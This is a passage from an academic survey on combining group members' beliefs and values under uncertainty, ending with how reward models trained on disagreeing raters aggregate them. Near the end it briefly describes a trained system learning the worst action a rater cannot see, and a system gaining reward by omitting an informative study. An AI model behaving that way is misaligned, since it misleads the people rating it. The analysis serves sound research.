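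Gajdos and colleagues prove that, when preferences are diverse enough, anyone who isn't neutral towards uncertainty must either dictate the group's ranking or have no weight in it. The result holds for many models of choice under uncertainty, including some in which tastes vary with the state. Someone is neutral in their sense if mixing two equally good options never makes her better or worse off. The worst-case group above is not neutral, because a fair coin toss between the claim and its denial is worth 0 whatever the claim's probability, while each alone has a worst case of −0.6. The theorem also limits how much it helps to apply the Pareto condition only where people share beliefs, since the two prize-seekers have the same range.

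Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of state-independent preferences. The members and the group need only have complete, consistent and continuous rankings, treat lotteries with known odds as expected-utility maximisers do, and respect *state-by-state dominance*, which means that an option with a better outcome in every state is better overall. If the members' values are independent and the group satisfies strong Pareto, everyone must be an expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs.

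The proof combines the Pareto condition, which lets the group consider each person's prospects separately, with state-by-state dominance, which lets it consider each state separately. Rankings that satisfy both conditions must add up a value for every combination of person and state. This brings back expected utility, which requires shared probabilities. To avoid this, the group has to give up one of the conditions, and the unanimous-probability rule gives up completeness.

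### When the members are unsure themselves

Completeness is a demanding assumption for the members too. Rater 1 might be able to say only that T's probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. Danan and colleagues therefore allow each member to have a range of probabilities and to prefer one option only when it is better under every probability in her range. They prove that, if the members' values are independent, the group respects all their shared preferences if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights, and its probabilities lie in the range of every member who has positive weight.

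Their example is a European climate policy. The French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. If both governments are to count, the European Commission must use probabilities between 40% and 50%, a narrower range than either government's.

The same approach works for the bypass if the raters' ranges overlap. Suppose rater 1's range for T is 0.4 to 0.8 and rater 2's is 0.2 to 0.6. X is worth anything from −0.8 to 0.4 to each of them, so neither prefers it to Y, and there is no agreement for the group to follow. Overlap always removes spurious agreements of this kind. If both raters prefer an act, they both prefer it at a probability they share, and so does a group that adds their utilities at that probability.

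If the raters' probability ranges don't overlap, at least one rater must have zero weight. A rater with an exact probability also sets the group's probability whenever she has any weight, whether or not she has better evidence. For example, if rater 1 puts T at exactly 0.5 and rater 2's range is 0.2 to 0.6, a group that gives rater 1 any weight must adopt 0.5.

The escape also depends on treating all the probabilities in a range as equally plausible. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability has a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for less plausible ones. A person judges one option at least as good as another if, under every probability, its expected utility falls short of the other's by no more than that probability's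 penalty. She therefore accepts larger shortfalls under less plausible probabilities.

The group must respect each member's judgement about acts that affect only her. It must therefore be at least as tolerant of losses under any given probability as every member it counts, after adjusting for weights. Some probability must have zero penalty for the group, so that probability must also have zero penalty for each of those members. There must therefore be a probability that they all consider most plausible.

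Suppose both raters consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, but rater 1 finds 0.51 the most plausible and rater 2 finds 0.50. Both can have weight if we consider only their ranges, which are identical, but one must have no weight if we also consider which probability each finds most plausible.

How much this matters depends on whether a group should reason with penalties at all, because doing so can make its preferences intransitive. Someone might accept a possible loss of 0.1 to move from one option to a second, and another 0.1 to move to a third, but refuse a possible loss of 0.2 to move directly from the first to the third. Nakamura argues that grades of plausibility are worth accepting intransitivity for, but also proves that requiring the group's preferences to be transitive doesn't help, because the group must still use only probabilities that every member with positive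 weight considers most plausible.

### Agreement among people who share values

When the members' ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues instead restrict the Pareto condition to choices where people agree on values, rather than on probabilities as Gilboa and colleagues had required. People agree on values when they have the same utilities for the outcomes involved, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The restricted condition covers the choice about including a claim but not X, because the raters want different towns.

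If everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and each of the group's probabilities is a weighted average of probabilities the members consider plausible. The weights may differ from one average to the next. In the climate example, the Commission may now use any probability from 10% to 60%. This is still true if the French range narrows to 10%–30% and no longer overlaps with the British one.

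Changing the stakes shows why the group may not go outside this range. Suppose the claim is worth +1 if true but only −0.2 if false. Its expected value is then 0.04 at a probability of 0.2 and higher at 0.8, so both raters want to include it. A group that considered 0.1 plausible would find an expected loss of 0.08 at that probability and withhold the verdict that both raters share.

The theorem sets no minimum width for the group's range of probabilities. The town may use every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, as in Brunnermeier and colleagues' belief-neutral criterion, or it may choose just one. The restricted condition allows it to choose 0.8, which would mean siding with rater 1 about traffic.

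### When nobody is ready to judge

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, try to prevent the group from discarding its members' doubts. The ordinary Pareto condition applies when every member is confident enough to prefer an option. Kurata and Nakamura add a condition for when members withhold judgment. If no member judges option A at least as good as option B, the group may not judge it so either.

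This modest-sounding condition leads to another impossibility. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. The reform is worth 30 to Ann in one state and −70 in the other, and Bob's utilities are the reverse. Both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the state that favours Ann. At 0.8, Ann expects to gain 10 and Bob to lose 50. At 0.2, these figures swap. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each finds the reform better at some plausible probability. By the new condition, the group can't say so either. But their utilities from the reform add up to −40 in both states, so a group that gives them equal weight must judge the status quo at least as good as the reform.

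Kurata and Nakamura call this spurious unanimity among people who share a set of probabilities. Ann and Bob both hold back, Ann because of the high probabilities in the set and Bob because of the low ones. The general theorem, which requires independent values, allows a group to give weight to several people only if they all have the same exact probability. Otherwise, the group can give weight only to one person's values alone.

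The example seems a better argument against the new condition than against using sets of probabilities. Ann doesn't know whether the reform would help her, and Bob doesn't know whether it would help him, but both can work out that it would harm one of them more than it would help the other. That gives the group a reason for its verdict that neither of them has when considering only their own prospects.

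The same condition is much less restrictive when people are unsure about their values instead of the facts. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, consider people who agree on the probabilities but each have several possible utility functions. For every way of picking one utility function from each person, the group must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked. Nobody has to be a dictator, because the group can keep many utility functions and use different weights for each. In the earlier model, the group has only one utility function, which it must use with every probability it considers plausible.

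Under uncertainty, Kurata and Nakamura also find a workable version of their condition by applying it only where people share values. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both Ann and Bob in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it breaks even if the first state has a probability of 0.7. Ann's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Ann can't decide and Bob opposes the reform, so neither judges it at least as good as the status quo. A group that used only 0.8 would still expect to gain 10 from it. Kurata and Nakamura's condition rules this out, although Danan and colleagues' condition permits it.

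The new condition requires that, for any choice of one probability from each member's range, the group's range contains some average of them. If Ann contributes 0.6 and Bob 0.3, the group's range must include a probability between the two. Together, the two restricted conditions also imply that when all the members have the same range, the group must have it too.

### A group that still has to act

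The obvious objection to the unanimous-probability rule is that it often fails to rank the options when somebody has to choose. A town must eventually build the bypass or not, and a chatbot must include the claim or leave it out. The more the members disagree, the more often the rule fails, because fewer rankings hold across a wider range of probabilities.

If the group takes "no verdict" to mean that either option will do, a series of permissible choices can leave it worse off. Suppose an editor starts with a response that omits the claim. She may add it, since the rule doesn't rank the two versions. She may then remove it even if doing so loses 0.1 in value, because −0.1 lies inside the claim's range of −0.6 to +0.6. She is now back where she started but 0.1 worse off, although no step broke the rule. She could instead leave the response unchanged whenever the rule gives no verdict, but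 then the claim appears only if the writer of the first draft included it.

Danan and colleagues separate the problem into two stages. The group first rules out any option that is worse than another feasible one under the unanimous-probability rule. It then ranks what is left in a way that agrees with the verdicts it already has. They prove that if the final ranking is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition, we can describe it by giving each option a value of

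α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures caution. The worst-case rule is the most cautious version, with α = 1 for every option. For the claim, the formula gives −0.6α + 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6 − 1.2α, so the group includes it if α is below one half. α may vary between options, and some patterns of variation reproduce the choices of a group with a single probability.

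This answers the practical objection, but only by adding a judgement that the members' beliefs don't determine. Two groups with the same members and the same range can treat the claim differently because one is more cautious. A complete ranking also can't satisfy Kurata and Nakamura's restricted condition in every case. If both raters have the range 0.2 to 0.8, neither has a ranking between including the claim and leaving it out. The condition then forbids the group from ranking the two options in either direction, but a complete ranking must rank them in at least one.

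The two-stage method still has an advantage over choosing a probability at the start. It separates verdicts that hold whatever the truth about traffic is, such as the rejection of X at equal weights, from those that depend on how cautious the group chooses to be. Someone who disagrees with a decision can then see whether it depended on that level of caution.

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, offer a compromise that ranks every pair of options without using a range of probabilities. They weaken both unanimity and state-by-state dominance, which conflict with each other. The group must prefer an option if all the members prefer it and its outcome is at least as good for the group in every state. If only one of these is true, the group may prefer either option.

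Together with some standard conditions, this produces a mixture of two familiar ways of evaluating an option:

γ × (weighted sum of members' expected utilities, using their own beliefs) + (1 − γ) × (group's expected utility, using its own belief).

γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the group follows ex ante utilitarianism and respects every unanimous preference. If it is 0, the group maximises expected utility with a single belief. For any γ above 0, the group's utilities in the second part are the same weighted sum of the members' utilities. With equal weights, X has value 0.8 by the first method and −1 by the second, so the group prefers it to Y if γ is above 5/9. Z, the bypass with a park, has positive value by both methods, so the group prefers it to Y whatever γ is.

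Two examples show why someone might want an intermediate value of γ. One is the gentlemen's duel. In the other, a father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or an eight-year education for whichever does better in a test. Each child expects only a one-in-three chance of doing better, so both prefer the three-year degrees. But the eight-year education provides eight years of study in total, not six, whoever wins. A group that always follows unanimity allows the duel, and one that always follows state-by-state dominance pays for the eight-year education. With γ between 3/4 and 20/21, the group can forbid the duel and still give both children the three-year degree.

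The range depends on the numbers in the examples, and the theorem doesn't determine where γ should lie. With an intermediate value, the group also sometimes overrules all its members and sometimes chooses an option that is worse in every state by its own values. Ceron and Vergopoulos accept both consequences because they find neither principle compelling in every case. The belief in the second part of the formula is even less constrained, since it need not be related to the members' beliefs.

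## How a group should form its probabilities

A group needs one probability for each state if it wants to rank every option by expected utility or has to publish a forecast. Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto condition gives the group a weighted average of its members' probabilities. The condition assumes that the group should use any probability on which all its members agree. This can be a mistake, although it looks safe because the agreement on X went wrong only where the raters disagreed about traffic.

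### Agreement that comes from private information

In an example of Mongin's, an urn holds black balls and a few white ones, say 5%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even, that is, zero or two. All three know how the draws work.

Suppose both people draw white. Each reasons that the total is even only if the other also drew white, so each gives an even total a probability of 5%. Someone who had drawn black would have said 95%, so when the observer hears 5% from both, he infers that both drew white. He can then be certain that the total is two, and so even, although both people think an even total is very unlikely.

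Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this *complementary ignorance*. The two people agree only because each lacks what the other knows, and they would stop agreeing if they shared their information.

The restricted Pareto condition forces the group to make the same mistake. It treats a bet on an even total as a lottery, because both people give it the same odds. Both are indifferent between this bet and a bet for the same prize on a fair twenty-sided die landing on 1. The group must be indifferent too, so it must assign an even total a probability of 5%. Mongin and Pivato point out that Danan and colleagues' restriction to people who share values doesn't prevent this, because the two people may want exactly the same thing. The no-betting test doesn't prevent it either, because they already share a belief about the bet.

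A defender of averaging could say that the group should average the opinions people held before they drew, and then update on what their reports reveal. This gives the right answer, but the observer can get it from the reports alone, so the averaging adds nothing. Another defence is that the condition applies only to prior opinions, the ones people hold before they learn anything private. Mongin and Pivato reply that the line between a prior opinion and an updated one is partly a convention, since one analyst may treat as background knowledge what another treats as evidence. The opinions that matter for policy nearly always reflect some evidence already.

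Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that an observer who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition also knows enough to pool their private information. In the urn case, the first person's full beliefs give zero probability to her having drawn black, so the observer can infer what she drew.

The objection is strongest when the observer can infer the evidence behind people's opinions in this way. If he hears two people say 5% and doesn't know why, he may have no better information than their agreement.

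### Sharing opinions and sharing evidence

According to Mongin, trouble is likely whenever the members have different private information, the observer sees only the opinions they form from it, and the members don't tell each other those opinions. Suppose the two people at the urn announce their probabilities to each other. Each hears "5%", realises that the other drew white, and moves to 100%. Further announcements change nothing, and the observer can safely adopt the probability they agree on. Harder cases may need several rounds, and Mongin conjectures that no fixed number would be enough for all of them.

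Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior must agree once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But the opinion they agree on may not reflect everything they know between them. Suppose half the balls in the urn are white. Each person then gives an even total a probability of 50% whatever colour she drew, so announcing their opinions reveals nothing and they stay at 50%. If they told each other the colours instead, they would know the answer. Sharing evidence is therefore a more reliable remedy than sharing opinions, though people can't always say what their opinions are based on.

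Applying the Pareto condition only when the members' agreement is common knowledge does not avoid the impossibility if the group also prefers any option with a better outcome in every state. Mongin and Pivato report that Nehring tried this restriction in 2004, as did Chambers and Hayashi in 2014. Together, the two conditions imply that the members started with the same probabilities for the events that are common knowledge.

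Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, concludes more generally that we should judge a method of combining opinions partly by what it does after the members have learned from one another. People should take account of all their evidence, and another person's opinion is often evidence, because she may have seen something they haven't or may be a good judge of the subject. So once the members learn the opinions that the group is about to combine, most of them have a reason to change their own. Their new opinions may again be informative.

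In one model of this learning, due to Morris DeGroot and separately to Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, people repeatedly take weighted averages of their opinions. Suppose one person puts a claim at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.5. The first gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.2 to his, while the second gives 0.6 to his own and 0.4 to hers. After one round they are at 0.82 and 0.66, and further rounds bring both to about 0.77, which is the average of the original opinions with two thirds of the weight on hers. The weights come from the members' own views of whose judgement deserves respect, which is a better basis than an outsider's guess. But Bradley finds the model unsatisfactory as an account of rational learning, and it fails for the urn because two people who both say 5% will stay at 5% however often they average.

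### Averaging or multiplying

If the members of a group still disagree after sharing their evidence, a group that wants a single probability has to combine their probabilities. The two best-known methods are *linear pooling* and *geometric pooling*. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to one across all states.

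Suppose two members with equal weights assign a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Linear pooling gives 0.70. Geometric pooling is easiest to compute with odds. The members' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the square root of 9 × 1 is 3, so the group's odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

Now both members learn something that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies anyone's odds on the claim by four. The group can pool the members' old opinions and then update, or let the members update first and then pool their new opinions.

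| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Pool first, then update | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Update first, then pool | 0.886 | 0.923 |

With geometric pooling the order makes no difference. If every member's odds go up fourfold, so does their geometric mean.

With linear pooling, the order of pooling and updating matters because updating an average also changes its weights. The first member thought the evidence more likely than the second did, in the ratio 3.7 to 2.5. A group that pools first and then applies Bayes' rule in effect moves its weights to that ratio, much as Desai and colleagues' agent moved its weights towards the better predictor. A group that averages its members' updated opinions uses equal weights again. To get the same result as the first group, it would have to remember how likely each member had thought the evidence was and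 weight their opinions accordingly.

### Dietrich's theorem

The gap can be much larger than the one between 0.903 and 0.886. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes people who want the UK to stay in the EU because they all believe that leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers correctly predicted harm, and others because they think the advisers wrongly denied it.

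Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the advisers predicted harm and 80% sure that their prediction was right, whatever it was. Ben puts these at 10% and 20%. Both treat the two questions as independent. The table shows their probabilities for the four possibilities and the group probabilities that each method gives with equal weights.

| What the advisers said | Harm? | Ann | Ben | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
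| Predicted harm, rightly | Yes | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Predicted harm, wrongly | No | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Denied harm, rightly | No | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Denied harm, wrongly | Yes | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Ann and Ben both put the probability of harm at 0.74, and so does a group that pools their probabilities linearly. Then the government publishes the advice. If it predicted harm, Ann moves to 0.8 and Ben to 0.2. If it denied harm, Ann moves to 0.2 and Ben to 0.8. Their average is 0.5 in either case, so the group knows before publication that its probability will fall to 0.5. A trader could sell the group a ticket that pays a dollar if harm occurs for 70 cents, wait for publication, and buy it back for 55 cents, making a certain profit of 15 cents. A group that pools geometrically starts at 0.5 and stays there, but it overrules a probability on which both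 members agree.

Dietrich calls such agreement *indirectly spurious*, because it depends on beliefs that themselves depend on conflicting beliefs. He treats complementary ignorance as one version of it. He doesn't define the idea formally, because the standard model shows which events imply which others but not which belief a person reasoned from. Instead he weakens the Pareto condition to *minimal Pareto*, which excludes all these cases because it applies only when all members give the same probability to every event. Ann and Ben agree about harm but not about the advisers, so it does not apply to them.

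His theorem concerns a rule that turns the members' preferences into a group ranking. The members' values stay fixed while their beliefs may vary, provided there is always at least one state that nobody rules out. He requires that:

- the members and the group all rank options by expected utility;
- when everyone learns that some event has happened, the group's new ranking is its old ranking conditional on that event;
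- the group satisfies minimal Pareto;
- the group's preferences change continuously as the members' preferences change.

The only rules that meet these conditions combine the members' utilities as a weighted sum and their beliefs geometrically, with non-negative belief weights that add up to one. A slightly stronger Pareto condition makes the utility weights positive. The theorem holds with three or more states, and with only one it becomes Harsanyi's theorem. It fails with two because learning an event then either reveals the true state or tells the group nothing, so the second condition rules out very little.

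That condition accounts for most of the difference from Gilboa and colleagues' theorem. Their group maximises expected utility at each moment, but the theorem doesn't constrain how its beliefs change over time. In Dietrich's version of the duel, a group that pools linearly opposes the fight at first, though it would favour the fight assuming the second man has no superior weapon. When everyone learns that he has none, the group pools the men's new opinions and still opposes the fight. Such a group can't reliably carry out a plan. Dietrich conjectures that a rule could satisfy his conditions as well as the restricted Pareto condition only if a single member supplied the group's beliefs.

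Geometric pooling also solves the urn problem, at least on paper. Of the four possible pairs of draws, the first person rules out the two in which she drew black, and the second rules out the two in which he did. A state that any member with positive weight considers impossible gets a product of zero, so only "both white" remains possible, and the group becomes certain that the total is even. In general, if the members start from the same probabilities and differ only in which events they have learned, geometric pooling with positive weights gives the belief they would reach by sharing what they had learned. Each member's probabilities are the original ones, rescaled, on the states she hasn't ruled out, so the product keeps the original proportions on the states that nobody has ruled out.

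This works only if the states describe what each person has seen. If the observer asks just for the probability of an even total, both people answer 5%, and geometric pooling also gives 5%. Likewise, if Ann and Ben report only their probabilities for harm, geometric pooling gives 0.74 and the group falls to 0.5 on publication, as the linear group did. Linear pooling gives the same probability for harm however finely we divide the states. Dietrich acknowledges this advantage but doubts that it matters much in practice, because people's own probabilities change when someone draws their attention to new possibilities. That seems a fair point about models with poorly chosen states, but a group that collects only one number per claim still loses the main benefit of the geometric method.

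A single member's power to rule out states is also a danger. If ninety-nine members put a claim at 0.9 and one member is certain that it is false, geometric pooling makes the whole group certain that it is false. If the dissenter instead gives the claim a one-in-a-million chance, the group's probability is 0.88. The method therefore relies on nobody being certain without conclusive evidence. Dietrich's assumption that some state always remains possible for everyone is weaker. It ensures that the group can form a belief, but that belief may still be wrong.

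### Brandl's rule

Neither Dietrich nor Gilboa and colleagues say what the weights should be. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, regards this as a serious gap in theorems like Harsanyi's. In a group with as many members as outcomes, almost any utility function is some combination of the members' utilities, so a theorem that permits every combination may rule nothing out.

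His own rule leaves no weights to choose. The group's belief is the simple average of its members' beliefs, and its utility is the sum of their utilities, each rescaled to run from 0 for that person's worst outcome to 1 for her best. In the bypass example, rater 1's utilities become 1 for a busier town, 2/3 for no change and 0 for a quieter town, while rater 2's become 0, 2/3 and 1. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, the group's probability for T is 0.5. The group's expected utility is then 1 for X and 4/3 for Y, so it prefers Y.

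Brandl derives the rule, for groups of at least three people and at least four outcomes, from six conditions. Four are fairly routine:

- if everyone is indifferent between all options, so is the group;
- small changes in the members' preferences cause only small changes in the group's;
- the group treats members alike;
- no member can impose her belief on a group that would otherwise have held a different one.

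The fifth condition applies when a member who was indifferent between all options comes to prefer one of two options that the group finds equally good. If her new belief gives the possible outcomes of both options the same probabilities as the group's old belief did, the group must come to prefer that option too. The sixth condition limits which changes of mind may affect the group's ranking. It applies to any set of options where each option outside the set has a counterpart inside that everyone finds equally good. If this remains true after some members change their minds, and everyone's ranking within the set stays the same, the group's ranking within the set must also stay the same.

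The sixth condition fixes the weights and is also needed to separate beliefs from values. Hylland and Zeckhauser had to require that separation directly. The theorem has an exception for groups whose members' utilities are all either identical or exactly opposed.

Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range is a contestable ethical choice, as Sprumont's example of the two patients shows. Brandl thinks it reasonable only if the list of outcomes includes the best and worst that could happen to each person. Even then, rescaling gives someone with little at stake as much weight as someone with a great deal at stake.

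The rule treats expertise more oddly. It gives a traffic engineer's opinion about traffic the same weight as anyone else's. If she cares about none of the outcomes, it leaves her out, because a person who is indifferent between all options reveals no beliefs through her choices. If she develops even a slight preference, her belief and her wishes both count in full. If the rule no longer has to treat members alike, it can give her belief more weight, but she must keep that weight whatever the group is deciding.

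Brandl accepts that averaging can fail when people hold private information. In his example, two people consider three horses equally likely to win a race. One learns that horse 1 cannot run, and the other learns that horse 2 cannot run. Each then gives horse 3 a probability of one half, so the average is also one half, although their combined information shows that horse 3 will win. He replies that people with a common interest can tell each other what they know, and that people may disagree for reasons other than information, as the duellists probably do. His rule therefore suits a group whose members have already shared their evidence and consider each other about equally good judges.

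### Leaving the group's beliefs open

Gilboa and colleagues, Dietrich, and Brandl each use a single theorem to determine both what a group should value and what it should believe. Pivato and Tchouante see no reason to do both with one theorem, because how much each person's interests count is an ethical matter, while the group's beliefs should depend on evidence. The best way to combine opinions may also differ from case to case. They therefore look for a Pareto condition that determines the group's values but not its beliefs.

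Their condition depends on a fact that Henri Poincaré used to explain why people agree about roulette wheels. Suppose the raters are unsure what share of the town's traffic a bypass would carry, a number between 0 and 1. Rater 1 thinks larger shares likelier, with a probability density of 2x at share x. Rater 2 thinks smaller shares likelier, with a density of 2(1 − x). They disagree sharply about the first decimal digit of the share but hardly at all about the third:

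| Chance that the digit is 5 or more | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second digit | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Third digit | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

The gap shrinks to a tenth of its size with each further digit. Any two people whose beliefs have continuous densities will assign nearly the same probabilities to the values of a late enough digit, so a gamble on that digit is almost a lottery for both. Mark Machina, who brought the idea into decision theory, called this *almost-objective uncertainty*.

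Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto condition only to preferences that hold in the limit, as the gambles depend on later and later digits. They prove that a group satisfies the condition if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The condition doesn't restrict the group's beliefs, because late digits have nearly the same probabilities under every smooth belief. Gilboa and colleagues' condition also applies to events to which the members happen to assign the same probability, which is how it determines the group's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante's theorem also covers people who use ranges of probabilities, and it doesn't tie the group's caution to its members'.

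A second condition, on beliefs, applies to bets with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. If the members and the group all have exact probabilities, this condition makes the group's belief a weighted average of the members' beliefs but does not restrict the group's values. The urn bet is of this kind, so the second condition is open to the problem of complementary ignorance. A group can adopt the first condition without the second.

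The first condition leaves the group a great deal of freedom. Even if all the members hold identical beliefs and put T at 0.8, the group can put it at 0.1. Mongin and Pivato accept the same consequence in an earlier theorem of their own, which also leaves the group's probabilities unconnected to its members'. They say that this doesn't fully solve the problem of complementary ignorance but at least avoids giving a wrong answer. That defence is reasonable if somebody goes on to choose the group's beliefs with care, but the first condition alone doesn't give the group a forecast.

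### What the opinions rest on

A group can't form its probabilities well from its members' opinions alone, because it also needs to know whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose two doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each then sees a positive test result, which is four times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy, and moves to 80%. If both saw the same test, the group should also say 80%. If each ran her own test, with errors independent of the other's, the group should multiply the original even odds by four twice, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

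Linear and geometric pooling of the two reported numbers give 0.8 whether the doctors saw the same test or two different ones, which is right only if they saw the same test. Geometric pooling with weights that add up to two gives 0.94 in both cases, which is right only if there were two tests. Dietrich notes that such weights still fit his updating condition but overrule beliefs that all the members share in every detail, which even minimal Pareto forbids. Geometric pooling with weights that add up to one gets both cases right if the states record the result of each test, but the group then needs the doctors' probabilities for all those states.

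Both methods also have difficulty with expertise, because they give each member the same weight on every question. A group can't follow a traffic engineer on traffic and an economist on trade within a single pool. When members' values may change, a more general version of Dietrich's theorem lets the belief weights depend on what the members want but not on what they believe. Somebody has to decide whose judgement to trust before hearing the opinions, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

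## What a reward model learns when raters disagree about facts

A reward model gives each response one number, which must reflect everything that influenced the raters' choices. Suppose each rater scores a response by its expected utility under her own beliefs. The two bypass raters, who disagree about both the traffic and the kind of town they want, then both score X at 0.4 and Y at 0.

The developer sees only the raters' choices and usually infers their scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a rater picks X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is her score for X minus her score for Y. She picks X 50% of the time when d is 0, about 60% when d is 0.4, and about 98% when d is 4. With enough comparisons, the developer can estimate d from how often she picks X.

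### Why a comparison cannot separate belief from value

Very different people can have the same score for X. The last column shows what would happen to that score if a study proved that a bypass would make the town busier:

| Person | Probability of T | Value of busier | Value of quieter | Score for X now | Score for X if T is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.8 | +1 | −2 | 0.4 | 1 |
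| Rater 2 | 0.2 | −2 | +1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Someone already sure of T | 1 | +0.4 | any | 0.4 | 0.4 |

More comparisons of X and Y would only measure the 0.4 more precisely. That is enough for some purposes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. If a developer only has to choose between X and Y for these people, given what they believe now, the 0.4 is all he needs. But when the study comes out, he can't tell from it whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same.

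Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from behaviour, one in economics and one in machine learning. In both, several reward functions can explain the same choices. Economists care about this because they want to predict what people would do in conditions that nobody has observed, such as a much lower Danish tax on new cars.

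To separate belief from value, the developer needs the same rater's scores for outcomes she is sure about. Suppose she also compares Y with a response about a road that she knows will make the town busier, and with one about a road that she knows will make it quieter. Her probability for T is then

p = (score for X − score for quieter) / (score for busier − score for quieter).

The formula gives (0.4 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 0.8 for rater 1 and (0.4 − 1)/(−2 − 1) = 0.2 for rater 2. These results don't depend on the zero or unit of each rater's scale. The formula has to assume that each rater values a busier town equally in both states, because with state-dependent utilities, almost any belief could fit the rater's choices.

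A developer who knows what a rater believes may still be unable to work out her values from her scores. If rater 1 gives T a probability of 0.8, her score of 0.4 fits values of +1 for busier and −2 for quieter, but it also fits −1 and +6. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a similar example of a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did. She can't tell action *a* from action *c*, but she can recognise action *b* and compare it with what she saw. Even if the developer knows her beliefs and has unlimited comparisons, some reward functions that fit her choices rank *a* highest when it is the worst of the three, and training could then produce a system that does *a*.

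A known change in rater 1's beliefs would help identify her values. If a study raised her probability from 0.8 to 0.9, her score for X would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and only values of +1 and −2 would fit both scores.

### When all the raters want accuracy

Raters can disagree because they know different things or because they hold different opinions. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) draws this distinction for people who label abusive online comments. An average score means different things depending on why the raters disagreed.

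In the simplest case, raters differ only over whether a claim is true. As before, including the claim is worth +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, so a rater who gives it probability p scores including it at 2p − 1 and leaving it out at 0. If one rater gives it probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, their scores for including it are 0.8 and 0. The average is 0.4, the same score a single rater would give at probability 0.7. Averaging the scores is therefore equivalent to linear pooling of the beliefs, and it has the same trouble with private information and shared evidence.

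The pool gives more weight to raters who express stronger preferences. If the first rater cares three times as much about accuracy, her score becomes 2.4 and the average becomes 1.2. If the group's stake is the average of the raters' stakes, this corresponds to a belief of 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.5 weighted three to one. The first rater gets this extra weight even if she knows no more than the other rater. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a rater also seems to care more if she chooses more consistently, because the model measures the size of a preference relative to the noise in her choices. This favours both careful experts and partisans who never waver.

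"Wanting accuracy" has to include agreement about how bad the different errors are. Suppose the first rater gives the claim a probability of 0.6 and has values of +1 and −1 as before. The second gives it 0.9 but considers a false claim four times as bad as a true one is good, so his values are +1 and −4. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7. A group with their combined values of +2 and −5 would need a probability of 0.75 to match their total expected benefit from a true claim, but 0.84 to match their total expected harm from a false one, so no single probability works for both. Raters who check medical advice could easily differ in this way while all sincerely trying to be accurate.

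### When the raters want different consequences

The bypass raters differ over values as well as facts. Their average score for X is 0.4, so a reward model that learns the average ranks X above Y. No single probability would produce this average, because if the raters all used the same probability, whatever it was, their expected utilities would average −0.5. A developer who averages the scores has in effect adopted ex ante utilitarianism. The best defence of that view is that people may take risks with their own interests, which doesn't apply to paid raters.

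The average also has an odd effect on evidence. Suppose some versions of X include a traffic study that convinces both raters:

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X without a study | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X with a study showing T | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| X with a study showing F | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system trained on these averages gets a higher reward by recommending the bypass and leaving out the study, whatever the study found. Yet neither rater expects to lose anything by seeing it. Rater 1, for instance, thinks there is an 80% chance she would score X at 1 after seeing the study and a 20% chance she would score it at −2, which averages to her current score of 0.4.

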